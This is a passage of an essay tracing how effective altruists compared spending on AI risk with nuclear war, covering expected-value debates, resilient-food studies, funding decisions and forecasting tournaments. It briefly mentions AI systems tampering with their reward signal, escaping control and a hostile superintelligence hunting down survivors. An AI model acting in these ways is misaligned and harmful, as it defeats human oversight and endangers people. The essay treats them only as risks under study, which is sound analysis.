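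A reader called rehoot thought some of the probabilities seemed arbitrary or inaccurate, gave no credence to the ratio for the universe-destroying experiment, and suggested high, medium and low values for the estimates. Recumbent liked the idea but did not think the low value would be very helpful, since it would be zero because many people did not believe these disasters were possible. But if reasonable people would enter a zero, that is part of the uncertainty, and leaving it out makes the result look more certain than it is.

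The spreadsheet is also less useful for comparing AI risk with nuclear war than its huge ratios suggest. Counting 10³⁰ future minds separates dangers that could end humanity from causes that could not. When both dangers could end humanity, the number cancels, and the ranking still depends on *p*, *S* and *r*. Recumbent scaled value only by damage and effort, so he gave all the poorly understood disasters the same *r*, which assumes away multifoliaterose's objection to argument (D).

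### Discounting weak estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published a month before the spreadsheet appeared, Karnofsky explained why he would not act on such figures. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a better bet than one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are weak evidence and most restaurants are not that good. He argued that donors judging a charity should likewise start from a prior, a view of how much good such actions usually do, and move away from it only as far as the estimate for that charity is reliable.

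If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Take a prior of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 10:

- If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 10 / (1 + 1²) = 5.
- If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted value is 10 / (1 + 10²), or about 0.1.

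Karnofsky then considered the case where the error grows with the estimate. An estimate of *X* with an error of *X* has an adjusted value of *X* / (*X*² + 1), which falls as *X* rises above 1. A wild guess that a charity does a thousand units of good is therefore worth less than a wild guess that it does ten. He thought donors who ignored reliability would also reward secrecy, since a charity could announce a promising cause and disclose nothing about its operations. Multiplying a huge estimate by an arbitrary 10 percent or 1 percent would not reliably correct it, because the right discount might be far larger.

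The philosopher Toby Ord, writing for the charity Giving What We Can, agreed that estimates need adjusting. He replied that this is an argument about how to calculate expected value, not a reason to stop maximizing it. He also thought the bell curve was the wrong shape for cases with extreme stakes.

Kaas, whose essay MIRI paid for, built on the second objection. Under Karnofsky's prior, a value ten standard deviations above the average is about 10²² times less probable than the average, so the prior practically rules out exceptional charities before anyone looks at the evidence. Kaas quoted Shulman's observation that vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones, a difference that a bell curve makes almost impossible.

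Kaas then tried a simpler model, in which an estimate is either right or worthless. He took Salamon's figure as roughly ten cents per life saved and good foreign aid as $1,000 per life. AI research is then the worse use of money only if the chance that her estimate is right is below one in 10,000, even without counting future generations. The calculation is useful, but the model is too generous to AI research. An estimate can also be a thousand times too high, or the work can do harm, and Kaas himself granted that organizations tend to overrate their own effectiveness.

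The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. In a reply to *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, Karnofsky said he agreed with the title and always had. He thought the possibility of an enormous gain neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one. The remaining part of his argument is a demand for better evidence about *r*, which applies equally to work on nuclear war and work on AI.

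### Food without sunlight

The Felicifia thread includes a talk that Recumbent said he had given, under the name David Denkenberger. A decade later, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compared much more carefully how well money for researching and planning resilient foods and money for AI safety would protect humanity's long-term future. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, need little or no sun. Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could block sunlight for five to ten years, and by one estimate about 90 percent of the survivors would starve if the darkness lasted five.

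The team gave each input a range instead of a single value, drew tens of thousands of random combinations, and counted how often food came out ahead. They built two versions, one based on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes and one with inputs chosen by Anders Sandberg, one of the authors. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Input for resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
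|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale US–Russia nuclear war | 0.006–2% | 0.02–1.5% |
| Share of humanity's future potential lost in such a war | 1–90% | 5–10% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 3–90% | 10–50% |
| Cost of preparation | $26–190 million | $10–100 million |
| Years for which preparation stays useful | 5–50 | 30–150 |

The second row addresses recovery, which Shulman and others had argued about on LessWrong. The surveyed researchers estimated the loss at 42 percent on average and Sandberg estimated it at 7 percent, so more than a decade later specialists still differed by a factor of six.

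For AI, both versions used the same inputs, partly from a model by Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. On average, the inputs amount to a 5 percent loss of humanity's potential from AI, with 500 safety researchers at work by the time dangerous systems exist, each costing $6 million over a career. Doubling their work would avert another 3 percent of the bad outcomes. In the LessWrong formula, *S* is then $3 billion, *p* is 5 percent, and *r* is about 0.04 percent, given the diminishing returns that Denkenberger and colleagues assumed. A dollar buys roughly 8 × 10⁻¹³ of humanity's potential. They also expected each new researcher to add 2.3 people to the eventual field, including the recruit, which raises the figure to nearly 2 × 10⁻¹². Salamon's estimate implies a figure roughly 600 times as large.

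In the survey version, the next dollar for resilient foods did 400 times as much good on average as a dollar for AI safety, and the probability that food was the better buy was 98 percent. In Sandberg's version, it did 100 times as much good on average, and the probability was 99 percent. Even the last dollar of a $100 million food program did about six times as much good in the survey version and about four times as much in Sandberg's, with probabilities of 84 and 93 percent that food was the better buy.

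Most of the gap at the first dollar comes from neglect. Less than $1 million had gone directly into the project, while the team valued AI safety as if it already had $3 billion. The survey is also weak evidence. Only eight of 32 researchers answered. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, the charity that ran the survey and promotes resilient foods, and two had co-written the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledged all this, and added that the wording of the questions presupposed that preparation would help. They also warned that the average in the survey version depends heavily on a small chance of very high value, which is the kind of result Karnofsky would discount most. They trusted the probabilities more than the ratios.

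To reverse the result, the team had to move the three to five most important inputs to their pessimistic ends at once. But this tested the result only within ranges the team had chosen. If the loss expected from AI were 50 percent instead of 5, a dollar for AI safety would buy ten times as much, and AI would overtake the last dollar of the food program in both versions. The team also noted that superhuman AI would end the usefulness of resilient foods early, either by destroying humanity or by supplying better technology. Sandberg's version assumes that preparation lasts about 75 years on average. If it lasted seven or eight, its value would fall about tenfold. Combined with the higher expected loss from AI, this would roughly eliminate the hundredfold lead of the first dollar spent on the food program.

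The comparison is also narrow, because Denkenberger and colleagues compared AI safety as a whole with only one neglected way of limiting the damage from nuclear war, feeding the survivors. Preventing a war would be better, but they set prevention aside because it already received billions of dollars a year. A large, well-funded problem can contain a cheap, neglected opportunity, so a low score for nuclear war in general would not rule out a high score for feeding survivors.

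A cause can be the better use of the next dollar and still deserve a smaller total budget. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues applied the same method to disasters that disable industry. They estimated a 50 to 88 percent chance that spending about $40 million on preparation would be more cost-effective than spending on AI safety, but still concluded that AI safety was more important and should get more money in total.

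## How effective altruists later compared AI with nuclear war and other risks

Effective altruists try to work out how their money and time can do the most good, and many of them looked to GiveWell for advice. By mid-2010, several people had asked GiveWell about SIAI. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), posted that June, Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He didn't think SIAI was a strong opportunity for donors.

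The day before *Other Existential Risks* appeared, Paul Crowley asked in the comments how any charity that helps people now alive could match one that reduced existential risk even slightly. Karnofsky agreed with the point "if taken literally", but saw an "enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that donors should support existential risk charities. He wasn't convinced that any proposal he had heard for reducing existential risk directly did more for humanity's survival than ordinary good works, which leave people richer and more capable. It also bothered him that the arguments would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the staff. Such an argument applies to any danger that could end humanity, so it gives no reason to rank AI above nuclear war.

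Nick Beckstead answered that voting can be reasonable even though a vote in a swing state has roughly a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. He found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could cut existential risk by one in a billion. Karnofsky did not object to acting on small probabilities. He would have paid to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the estimate, but he had no estimate he trusted for SIAI's chance of success.

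### GiveWell's verdict on SIAI

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at SIAI. SIAI was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in somewhat more, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. When Karnofsky asked whether more money would let it expand, they replied that "we don't have immediate plans for more funding", though a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. This weakens claim (2), about where donors get the most for their money, because an extra dollar achieves little at an organization with no plan for spending it. SIAI's representatives later told Karnofsky that it could use more money after all, but gave no details.

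Karnofsky accepted many of SIAI's controversial premises but doubted that it had the right team. He wanted to see achievements outsiders could recognize, such as patents, publications or useful software. SIAI was trying to publish more, but worried that releasing widely applicable AI techniques would help somebody build an unsafe AI first.

Karnofsky (2012) gave his full assessment in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published that May. He imagined that SIAI had built what it believed to be a Friendly AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still thought switching it on had a more than 90 percent chance of ending in disaster, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He thought it safer to build AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which calculates routes and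 shows them to a person, who chooses one. Given SIAI's finances at the time, he thought withholding money was probably better for its mission than donating. But like multifoliaterose, he judged the organization separately from the importance of the problem. He found existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and planned to investigate it.

Luke Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, conceded that its arguments were often vague and that many complaints about its past competence were right. He still thought AI was probably the most important existential risk. He added to the familiar argument that a Friendly AI would deal with the other dangers, saying that success against engineered diseases or nanotechnology would only buy a few years or decades before the next threat. He also thought AI was probably the first existential risk humanity would have to face, partly because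 some people would survive most other disasters, perhaps in bunkers with stored food, while a hostile superintelligence could hunt the survivors down.

The point about survivors is the most useful for a comparison with nuclear war, because it concerns how often each kind of disaster would be final. Muehlhauser gave no figures for it, and he wrote that he could share only a tiny fraction of his evidence in a blog post.

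### All catastrophes or only existential ones

By January 2014 GiveWell was investigating global catastrophic risks in general, and Muehlhauser objected that it was spending time on risks that "knowably don't matter" to the long-term future. He and Yudkowsky argued about this with Karnofsky in *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014).

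Karnofsky pointed out that rapid progress had lasted only since the Industrial Revolution and that nobody fully understood its causes. He argued that any disaster of unprecedented size might therefore end it for good, and that nobody knew enough to say exactly which disasters could finish humanity. Yudkowsky replied that a disaster with a 90 percent chance of permanently preventing expansion into space matters 90 times as much as one with a 1 percent chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that the real differences were so large. He drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change, each with a thin slice for outcomes that humanity never recovers from, and Yudkowsky agreed with both.

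Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were in effect arguing about *q*, the chance of never recovering. They nearly agreed on it for familiar dangers but disagreed about AI. Yudkowsky expected something without precedent, such as self-improving AI, to decide humanity's future, so he thought keeping the present economy going would not be enough. Karnofsky also expected AI to be one of the big disruptions at some point, but he thought people had a very bad record of predicting the course of history and a good record of improving things without a grand plan. He also said his job was to advise philanthropists on many options, so he needed to know about more than one.

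All three thought it mattered how neglected a cause was. Karnofsky complained that Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* argued for reducing existential risk without accounting for how much people were already doing about it. Yudkowsky agreed that the argument was incomplete, since at some level of spending the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. He had just applied this principle to his own institute, MIRI. After it raised more than expected relative to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches people to reason better, he announced that the next dollar would now do more good at the center.

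Muehlhauser also reported that Anna Salamon no longer considered her 2009 estimate of eight lives per dollar robust. She had originally found that different inputs gave answers within a factor of ten of each other. Steven Kaas had based his comparison with foreign aid on that estimate, so her change of view weakens his comparison too.

### How Open Philanthropy chose

By 2014 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was choosing which of these risks to work on. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014), Alexander Berger said he would pick biosecurity (pandemics and biological weapons), research on cooling the planet artificially, and AI, in that order. Karnofsky added a note that he thought AI was considerably more promising than Berger did.

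Berger left out nuclear war because he judged it "more crowded", not because he thought it less harmful. Foundations were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security. Apart from climate change, he knew of no other global catastrophic risk that got more than single-digit millions from philanthropy. But he applied this test unevenly. The US government had spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, and Berger counted that in the cause's favor because a foundation might influence how the government spent it, although a foundation might also influence nuclear policy.

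Coefficient Giving's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a separate investigation written mostly before early 2015, gave more specific reasons. American and Russian arsenals had been shrinking since the Cold War and might keep shrinking without more philanthropy, and the people interviewed saw few ways for a new funder to speed this up. The investigators saw larger gaps in policy work outside the United States and in advocacy within it. They had not thoroughly examined how likely a nuclear war was or what its effects would be. Open Philanthropy thus passed over nuclear war mainly because it considered the cause less neglected and less tractable, without making the numerical estimate multifoliaterose had asked for.

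In March 2015 GiveWell still ranked biosecurity first, according to its *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015), partly because the cause suited a full-time specialist. It considered AI the only risk that was possibly more threatening. Staff had attended a conference on AI risk, after which a wide range of experts signed an open letter supporting research into its dangers. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research. The letter made the cause more credible, but Musk's money made it harder to tell what gaps remained.

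In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI a higher priority, planning to give it more of its senior staff's time than any other cause. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky put at least a 10 percent chance on "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His biggest reservation had been tractability, because he had expected technical work to be obsolete by the time it was needed. The shorter timescale weakened that worry, and researchers had shown him problems that were already worth working on, such as how to stop a system from tampering with the signal that rewards it. He could think of no other development that was as likely to transform the world so soon and had so wide a gap between its best and worst outcomes. That is a reason to rank AI highly on importance, but he did not calculate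 what a dollar would achieve against AI risk compared with nuclear war.

### Probabilities

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that the chance of existential catastrophe in the century from 2021 was one in 10 from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. These were one person's judgments, but a larger group gave theirs in a tournament in 2022.

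The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts, explained their reasons, tried to persuade one another and revised their answers, and they could earn money for being persuasive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few changed their minds. The median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent.

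| Estimate | AI | Nuclear war | AI risk divided by nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: existential catastrophe, 2021–2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Experts in each field: extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | about 5 |
| Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | about 5 |

The experts thought extinction from AI and extinction from nuclear war were each seven or eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, so the ratio between the two risks was almost the same for both groups. This match is partly a coincidence, because specialists in AI supplied one of the experts' figures and specialists in nuclear war supplied the other. Ord's ratio is much higher because his AI figure is far above the superforecasters', while his nuclear figure is close to theirs. Compared with the experts, he put AI about three times as high and nuclear war less than a fifth as high. His estimates also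 cover more than extinction, which should raise both figures.

The experts were not a neutral sample. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out before the end. The wording of questions can also greatly change the answers. When the organizers surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the estimated probability of extinction by six orders of magnitude. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on people used to thinking about probabilities, but nobody had measured the effect in the tournament.

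By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* showed that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had done so by more. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent probability to the progress that occurred on four AI tests, while the experts had given it 24.6 percent. One of the tests was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, a result the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance.

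This is only a moderate reason to distrust their low figure for AI. Across all the resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than if they had simply assumed that nothing would change. People who forecast the short term well were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest. A forecaster can also be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

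Vasco Grilo, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, thought almost everyone had exaggerated the danger of extinction from nuclear war. He put it at 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year, or about one in 170 billion. He first multiplied three numbers:

- a 1.31 percent yearly chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war
- a 4.22 percent chance that the world then produces too little food
- a one in a million chance that humanity then dies out

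The product is 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰. He derived a second estimate, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, from the death tolls of past wars and took the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). An ordinary average would have been about 47 times as high.

The weakest input is the one-in-a-million figure, which Grilo took from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A commenter objected that this is how often species die out in general, and is a poor guide to the risk for a species that has just run short of food. Grilo answered that humans are normally much safer than other mammals and would be in a similar position only when food was short. He was assuming that people are this resilient, without evidence from a comparable famine. Another commenter pointed out that if there is even a 10 percent chance that the true risk exceeds 0.001 percent, then the average must exceed 0.0001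 percent, which is more than 100,000 times Grilo's figure. Grilo's precision is unjustified, so his number is best read as the reasonable claim that starvation after a nuclear war is very unlikely to kill everybody.

Carl Shulman agreed with the general claim and thought Ord's nuclear figure was too high, but he replied that most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect. He argued that a war could wreck international cooperation, lead states to release biological weapons, or destroy the economies of NATO countries and leave China to develop powerful AI, which he thought could make a dictatorship permanent. Grilo wanted evidence that such outcomes were likely, and argued that anyone worried about them should work on them directly.

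In his reply, Shulman still favored work on AI over work on nuclear risk. He had previously supported marginal spending on nuclear risk at less than 1 percent of the level for AI, and he thought recent progress in AI lowered that share. He would make an exception for unusually powerful ways of preventing a nuclear war, which he considered extremely scarce. He thought measures to feed countries outside the war should be judged against other work mainly by how many living people they would save. Denkenberger and colleagues reached a very different judgment about resilient foods.

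### Money and neglect

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on doing good with their careers, now considers the problems raised by advanced AI the most pressing in the world, because of their scale and because promising work on them is neglected. Its early profile of the cause, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, was published when AI safety research received well under $10 million a year. By July 2025, Open Philanthropy's website listed programs on AI, biosecurity, forecasting and general capacity building under global catastrophic risks, but none on nuclear weapons.

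Meanwhile nuclear philanthropy shrank. The MacArthur Foundation was the largest funder in 2012, giving $8.5 million, according to GiveWell's *Nuclear security*. It made its final grants in 2023, and its exit removed about a third of the field's philanthropic funding. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023) put the remaining funding at about $30 million a year. The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had planned to give around $10 million a year, but FTX collapsed. The first grant round of Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* drew nearly 500 applications, and the fund awarded $5.4 million out of more than $68 million in promising proposals. Many people evidently wanted to do the work, but the number of applications doesn't measure how much risk they would have reduced.

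By Grilo's figures, AI is still the more neglected problem. He put spending on reducing nuclear risk at about $4 billion a year, nearly all from governments, which is about fifty times the roughly $80 million spent on AI safety research in 2023. If an extra 1 percent of spending cuts each risk by the same proportion, the per-dollar formula favors AI by a factor of about 250 using the superforecasters' probabilities, about 5,000 using Ord's, and about 60 million using Grilo's own.

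Both totals are uncertain. The nuclear total is based on a guess by 80,000 Hours that spending was between $1 billion and $10 billion, and the AI total leaves out safety work inside companies. If that work made the AI total ten times as large, the factor of 250 would fall to 25. By this measure, AI safety was still more neglected than nuclear risk in 2023, though it was no longer the tiny field it had been in 2010.

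People also disagree about whether to count government money when judging how neglected nuclear risk is. Grilo argued that foundations supplied only about 1 percent of nuclear spending, so MacArthur's departure barely made the problem more neglected. A critic replied that foundations can pay for independent advice and criticism that governments won't buy. The critic's point is stronger for particular projects, because a government's spending on its own diplomats and early-warning systems does little to fill a gap in outside scrutiny of its nuclear strategy.

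Founders Pledge's case for continued nuclear work relies on gaps of this kind. It argued that the largest wars would do disproportionately more damage than small ones, so donors should concentrate on stopping a war from growing. Most funders try to prevent the first use of a nuclear weapon and neglect what happens afterwards, such as whether leaders can still communicate and end the fighting. Founders Pledge also warned that arsenals could grow again, because China was expanding its own and arms control was apparently collapsing. That prospect undermines Open Philanthropy's earlier reason for expecting progress without more philanthropy. Founders Pledge admitted that nobody knows which measures work best, and recommended spreading money across several.

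### Whether existential risk should be the only priority

All these comparisons measure a cause's value to the long-term future by how much it helps prevent an existential catastrophe. Bostrom had recommended this approach in his Maxipok rule, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without such a catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, and his co-author Assadi argued that the rule is too narrow because an action can also improve the futures in which humanity survives.

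They split the value an action adds into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do. If an action changes these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, it adds

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

Maxipok depends only on the first term. In one of their examples, a strong world government would eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction by bioterrorism, but would make the future 5 percent worse by locking in more authoritarian control. If this is the only risk and *K*₀ is 1, the first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. Maxipok recommends the world government, although that government would make things worse overall.

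The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best achievable, because then the second term would always be small. Bostrom had suggested that sufficiently good civilizations might all converge on the best path. MacAskill and Assadi doubted this, since a permanent dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. They expected that decisions made this century could last indefinitely, especially those about who controls advanced AI, what rights digital minds have and who owns resources in space. They therefore recommended postponing some irreversible decisions and preventing any one country or company from dominating advanced AI.

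The weight this argument deserves depends on whether such decisions would last, which is as hard to estimate as the risk of extinction. If they would, donors have more reasons to work on AI, including on problems unrelated to machines escaping control, and the indirect harms Shulman described matter more. A nuclear war that humanity fully recovered from could still determine which governments and values shaped advanced AI, and that loss would appear in the second term even if the first were zero.
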